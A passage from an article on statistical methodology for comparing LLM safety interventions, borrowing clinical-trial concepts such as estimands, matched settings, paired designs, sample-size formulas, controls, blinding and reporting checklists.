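| Treatments | A drug added to a background therapy, against that therapy alone | A guard layer added to a model, against the model alone, both at stated decoding settings |
| Population | The patients the result should apply to | The harmful requests the result should apply to |
| Variable | The outcome recorded for each patient | The label on one response, or on the worst of K |
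| Summary | For example, a difference in average outcomes | For example, a difference in attack success rate (ASR) |

The definition also has to cover what ICH calls intercurrent events. These happen after treatment starts and change what a measurement means or whether it exists, as when a patient switches drugs or dies. In a safety test, a response may reach the length limit, turn into nonsense or be interrupted by a guard.

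Suppose a model gives 100 responses, of which 10 are harmful, 70 are refusals and 20 reach the length limit before any harmful content appears. With a higher limit, 8 of those 20 would have become harmful. The ASR depends on how the team treats the unfinished responses.

| Rule for unfinished responses | Counterpart in drug trials | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the text written so far | Use outcomes from before the event | 10% |
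| Leave them out | Analyse only patients without the event | 12.5% |
| Raise the limit and judge the full response | Estimate the outcome had the event not occurred | 18% |
| Count them as failures | Treat the event itself as a bad outcome | 30% |

Leaving out answers cut off by the length limit is the riskiest choice in a comparison. If a fine-tuned model writes longer answers than the original, this removes different requests from each arm, and ICH warns against comparing groups selected in this way. The third rule usually requires guesswork in medicine, but a tester can raise the limit and see the full answer.

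ICH also distinguishes sensitivity analyses, which check the assumptions behind an estimate, from analyses that estimate something else. Rescoring the same responses with a reworded judge prompt is a sensitivity analysis if the definition of harm stays the same. Rerunning both arms at another temperature changes the estimand, so a different result doesn't mean the first was wrong.

### The steps

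The protocol below combines these rules with the methods of the matched studies.

| Step | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the estimand, including the settings | Rates that measure different things, such as one response against the worst of 50 | Runs that don't follow the definition |
| 2. Fix the matching rule in advance | Settings chosen because they gave the largest gain | Equal values that produce unequal randomness |
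| 3. Run both arms on the same requests | Easier requests in one arm | Requests selected in a way that favours one arm |
| 4. Test both arms at every chosen setting | Gains that come from the settings, and interactions | Behaviour at untested settings |
| 5. Draw several responses per request | Lucky or unlucky single draws, and rare failures | Judge errors, which accumulate with more responses |
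| 6. Add a null control and a positive control | Changes caused by the software or scoring, and tests too weak to detect a change | Chance differences between training runs |
| 7. Blind the judge | Labels influenced by knowing the arm | Errors caused by a model's writing style |
| 8. Set an equivalence margin | Treating "no significant difference" as "no difference" | A real loss that fits inside a generous margin |
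| 9. Report every cell, and refusals of harmless requests | Averages that hide reversals, and safety gained by refusing everything | Kinds of harm absent from the requests |

The matching rule in step 2 could be "both arms at temperature 1, with no cut-offs and a limit of 4,096 tokens", or "each system at the settings its developer published before the test". The team has to write the rule down before seeing any results. If a team tries 49 settings that all have the same true gain, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 1.8 points, the largest estimate will exceed the true gain by about 4 points on average. Testing every setting on the same requests would correlate the errors, which would reduce the excess but not remove it.

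Using the same requests in both arms doesn't make a comparison fair if the choice of requests favours one arm. The FDA guidance gives the example of a trial in which many of the patients have already failed to respond to the control drug, which biases the comparison towards the new one. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of giving a harmful response to each of 200 requests, and a team keeps only the 100 or so that produced harmful responses. If the team counts those first responses as the baseline and generates new ones with a guard that has no effect, the ASR will still fall from 100% to about 50%. Generating new responses in both arms removes this artifact. In a comparison of two different models, though, a set built from one model's failures still favours the other.

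A baseline copied from an earlier paper has a similar weakness. Medical researchers call this an external control. Under the FDA guidance, it is usable only in unusual circumstances, because researchers can't ensure that the groups are comparable. A published ASR may have been measured with a different chat format, engine or judge, so the team should rerun the baseline alongside the treated model.

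### A two-by-two example

Suppose a team tests a model and a safety fine-tuned version of it, both at temperature 1 and under greedy decoding, and finds the following shares of harmful responses.

| | Temperature 1 | Greedy decoding | Effect of greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24% | 16% | −8 points |
| Fine-tune | 15% | 11% | −4 points |
| Effect of the fine-tune | −9 points | −5 points | |

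If the team had tested only the baseline at temperature 1 and the fine-tune under greedy decoding, it would have reported a fall of 13 points. That difference is the sum of the fine-tune's average effect over the two settings (−7 points) and greedy decoding's average effect over the two models (−6 points). The two averages always add up to the reported difference in a two-by-two design like this one, because the interaction cancels out. With the settings swapped, the team would have reported a fall of only 1 point, because greedy decoding would have helped the baseline instead.

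The interaction is the difference between the fine-tune's two effects, −5 minus −9, or +4 points. Most of it arises because greedy decoding leaves less harm to remove. If the fine-tune reduced harm by the same proportion at both settings, the interaction would still be +3 points.

The average effect of −7 points is useful for dividing up the 13 points, but it may not describe any real service. A paper that reported only the average would omit the two figures that operators need.

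With all four cells, readers can also check the ranking. The fine-tune's worse result, 15%, is lower than the baseline's better one, 16%, so no pairing of these two settings would make the baseline look safer. The 1-point margin could easily be chance, but a larger one would settle which model is safer at the tested settings, even if people disagreed about how to match them.

### How many requests

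When both arms answer the same requests, the required number depends mainly on how many labels differ between the arms. Let f be the share of requests with different labels and d the true difference between the two rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, a team needs about

n = (1.96 · √f + 0.84 · √(f − d²))² / d²

requests. With f at 15% and d at 5 points, n is about 470. On average, about 47 of those requests would get a harmful response only from the baseline and 23 or 24 only from the treated model, with the same label in both arms for the rest.

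| Labels that differ | 5-point difference | 3-point difference | 2-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 312 | 870 | 1,960 |
| 15% | 469 | 1,306 | 2,941 |
| 25% | 783 | 2,178 | 4,904 |

Detecting a fall from 20% to 15% would take about 900 requests per arm if each arm used separate requests, almost twice as many as if both arms shared the same ones. A pilot run can estimate f, the share of requests whose labels differ between arms. The pilot should use the same temperature as the main test, because sampling makes more labels differ.

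Many safety tests are smaller than this. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that common sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests and that researchers often use part of a set. They calculate that if 75 of 150 requests succeed, the 95% interval for the ASR runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. A paired comparison is more precise, but if labels differ between the two conditions on 15% of 150 requests, a team would still have only about a 35% chance of detecting a true 5-point gain. The measured gain would have to exceed about 6 points to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction would overstate the true effect.

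An interaction is harder to measure than a gain at one setting because it is a difference between two differences. With 470 requests and 15% of labels differing at each temperature, the 4-point interaction in the example would have a margin of error of about 5 points, assuming the changes at the two temperatures are unrelated. Detecting it reliably would take nearly 1,500 requests. A team with 470 can report its estimate of the interaction, but a non-significant result wouldn't show that the gain is the same at both temperatures.

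Drawing more responses per request reduces the noise from sampling. If sampling causes two-thirds of the variance in the paired differences, five responses per request would cut the number of requests needed from about 470 to about 220. The total number of responses in each arm would rise from 470 to 1,100, so this makes sense only when good requests are scarce or the team also wants an any-of-K rate. The analysis has to account for the fact that the five responses to one request are not independent.

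One way to do so is with a mixed model, a regression that separates variation between requests from other variation. In its report AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three capability benchmarks. It found that mixed models could measure uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods and estimate each question's difficulty. The same approach could identify the requests that account for most of an interaction.

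### Controls, blinding and margins

A guard layer with its blocking switched off works like a placebo. This null control is reassuring only if the test could have detected a change, an ability the FDA guidance calls assay sensitivity. Two drugs can get similar results because both work or because neither does, and some trials of drugs known to be effective still fail to distinguish them from a placebo. Safety tests have the same problem when the requests are too easy to refuse. If every arm refuses all 470 requests, the null control passes and the two arms look equivalent, but the team has learned almost nothing about the guard.

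A positive control, a change known to affect safety, shows whether a test can detect a difference. One candidate is a system prompt that stresses safety, which had a large effect in the SORRY-Bench experiments. If adding such a prompt makes no difference in a new test, the team needs harder requests before it can interpret any other null result.

Blinding should cover the researchers as well as the judge. The FDA guidance warns that knowing the treatment can influence which results researchers exclude and which statistical analysis they choose. A team can call the arms A and B until it has settled all exclusions, and fix the judge's instructions before scoring either arm. Guard layers make blinding harder because their stock refusal message reveals the arm. Replacing every plain refusal in both arms with the same neutral sentence would hide most of these clues, as long as the team defines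 "plain refusal" in advance. Even with blinding, the team needs human labels from each arm.

The equivalence margin matters most when a team claims that a cheaper guard is as good as the current one. In drug trials, the margin must be no larger than the smallest benefit the established drug reliably provides, or a useless drug could pass, and in practice it should be smaller still. Heres and colleagues criticise two trials that required the new drug to keep only slightly more than 60% of the older drug's effect. If the current guard lowers the ASR by 9 points and the margin is 5, the replacement could lose more than half of that benefit and still pass. A margin of 2 points would preserve at least 7 of the 9 points, but would take about 3,200 requests if 15% of labels differ.

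Publishing every cell protects against misleading averages. In Kadadekar's compression audit, each of the 36 pairs of quality and safety measures was positively correlated in some models and negatively correlated in others. A single correlation across all the models would have hidden this, just as an average over models can hide opposite temperature effects.

The harmless requests in step 9 need as much care as the harmful ones. Beyer and colleagues cite the question of how to stab a balloon to make it pop, which sounds violent but is clearly innocent. They contrast it with a request for help writing something like a phishing email to learn the warning signs, which a developer might reasonably want the model to refuse. Counting refusals of such ambiguous requests as mistakes would penalise a model for following its developer's policy.

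### Matched settings or recommended settings

One objection to equal settings is that nobody uses the systems that way. A developer may recommend temperature 0.6 for one model and 1 for another, and running both at 1 could be like giving a drug at a dose its manufacturer advises against. Heres and colleagues suggest asking the competing drug's manufacturer for a suitable dose, because it knows the drug best.

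Trial designers distinguish between explanatory trials, which test whether a treatment works under controlled conditions, and pragmatic trials, which test which option works better in ordinary practice. Equal decoding settings suit an explanatory comparison, such as whether a training method improves refusal, while each developer's recommended settings suit a pragmatic one, such as which of two products to buy. The two-by-two example covers both kinds of comparison if the baseline's developer recommends temperature 1 and the fine-tune's developer recommends greedy decoding.

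| Matching rule | Baseline | Fine-tune | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at temperature 1 | 24% | 15% | 9 points |
| Both under greedy decoding | 16% | 11% | 5 points |
| Each at its recommended setting | 24% | 11% | 13 points |
| Each at its most harmful tested setting | 24% | 15% | 9 points |

The 13-point gain is correct for a buyer who will follow both recommendations. The developer can't credit all of it to training, because the buyer could lower the baseline's rate by 8 points just by switching to greedy decoding. Publishing all four cells lets each reader find the comparison that applies to them.

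International guidance takes a similar position. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a network of government bodies that test AI, separates how a model generates output from how evaluators score it. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says that scoring should always be comparable, but that how strictly to standardise generation depends on the goal. To find out the most a model can do, evaluators may need to adapt the prompts and settings to that model.

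This guidance mainly covers capabilities and excludes refusal testing, so applying it to safety requires some care. The safety equivalent of the settings that give a model its highest capability score is the settings that produce the most harm, as in the last row of the table. A team that searches for those settings should choose them on one set of requests and measure the rate on another, to avoid inflating the result.

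Recommended settings can also hide unequal effort. If a team tries 20 configurations for its own fine-tune but uses the baseline's defaults, the fine-tune gets an unfair advantage. The team should try the same number of configurations for both arms. NAAIMES asks evaluators who refine a test over several rounds to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

### Equal values and equal doses

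Another objection is that temperature 1 can mean different things for two models, because their effective temperatures differ. Drug researchers have the same problem, because a milligram of one drug can be stronger than a milligram of another. MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* describes a dispute over CATIE, a large US trial of antipsychotics in which olanzapine was relatively more effective and had a lower dropout rate but the worst metabolic side effects. Some critics credited its effectiveness to a higher dose. By the usual conversion, about 20 mg of olanzapine equals 160 mg of ziprasidone, 800 mg of quetiapine or 6 mg of risperidone. The trial capped those three drugs at these doses but allowed up to 30 mg of olanzapine. Patients on ziprasidone typically took about 113 mg, 30% less than the 160 mg equivalent.

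Language models have no agreed table for converting one model's temperature to another's, and matching their average entropy can cancel part of a real safety gain. It is better to follow the FDA's advice and test several doses. If each arm runs at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, readers can compare whole curves. When the treated model's failure rate at its worst temperature is clearly below the baseline's at its best, a difference in effective temperature within that range can't explain the gain. When the curves overlap, the result depends on the conversion, and the team has to report that.

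### Cost

A two-by-two design with 470 harmful requests and five responses per request in each cell needs 9,400 responses. Adding 470 harmless requests, with one response each per cell, brings the total to 11,280. That is a lot of work for a small team, but a small fraction of the number of responses Prasad and Pal judged. If the guard screens only finished responses, the team can reuse stored responses and generate half as many.

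If a team can do only one run beyond a mismatched pair, it should run the treated model at the baseline's settings. In the example, this would split the 13 points into 9 from the fine-tune and 4 from the settings, but it would not measure the interaction.

A team can also use fewer requests in the less important cells. Beyer and colleagues propose that each benchmark include a small fixed subset for quick experiments, with the full set reserved for headline claims. They acknowledge the risk that researchers will come to accept subset results as sufficient. A subset of 150 requests could reveal a 15-point temperature effect but couldn't rule out a 5-point one.

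### A model can be rerun

A sceptic might also object that many of these methods exist because researchers can't test the same patient twice under the same conditions. Someone who has taken one drug may have recovered or got worse by the time they try another, so researchers assign patients to groups at random and compare averages. A model with fixed weights starts every request in the same state, so the team can give all the requests to both arms and doesn't need random assignment.

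This part of the objection is correct, and it makes safety comparisons considerably cheaper than drug trials. Mistakes are also easier to correct. Heres and colleagues could only speculate about the effect of a high risperidone dose, because testing it would have required another trial. Checking a suspicious ASR on an open model may take only an afternoon of computing, if the paper gives the settings.

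But the other safeguards address researchers' choices rather than patients' biology. A team can still choose favourable settings, compare different kinds of rate or adjust the judge after seeing the results. Quick reruns make this easier, since a team can try dozens of configurations in a day and publish only one.

A hosted model may change partway through a test, so the team should alternate requests between the arms or randomise their order. For a claim about a training method, each training run is like one patient in a clinical trial, so the team needs several runs of each recipe.

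### What to report

Medical researchers have had a checklist for reporting trials, CONSORT, since the mid-1990s. Safety evaluation has no equally established counterpart, but several groups have proposed parts of one. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft of voluntary practices, AI 800-2, and the NAAIMES guidance builds on that draft. The most detailed list for ASRs is Nguyen and colleagues' proposed minimum record. They don't claim to have every item for their own study, which shows how easily researchers lose such records when they don't plan to keep them.

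For a comparison of safety interventions, these proposals and the protocol above suggest the following list:

- The estimand, including both systems' settings, the number of responses behind each label, and the rule for unfinished or incoherent responses.
- The matching rule, the date when the team fixed it, and any later changes.
- The versions of the model, tokenizer, guard and engine, with the numerical precision, chat format, system prompt, length limit and the seeds used in practice.
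- The requests or their identifiers, how the team selected them, and whether either model's earlier failures influenced the selection.
- The judge's version, instructions, settings and threshold, with its error rates in each arm and whether the human labellers knew which arm they were reading.
- The label of every response, including failed calls, retries and verdicts that the software couldn't read.
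- The harmful-response rate and the refusal rate on harmless requests in every cell, with intervals for the intervention's effect at each setting and for the interaction.
- The results of the null and positive controls, the equivalence margin, and the variation between complete repeats of the experiment. Several responses within one run don't count as repeats.
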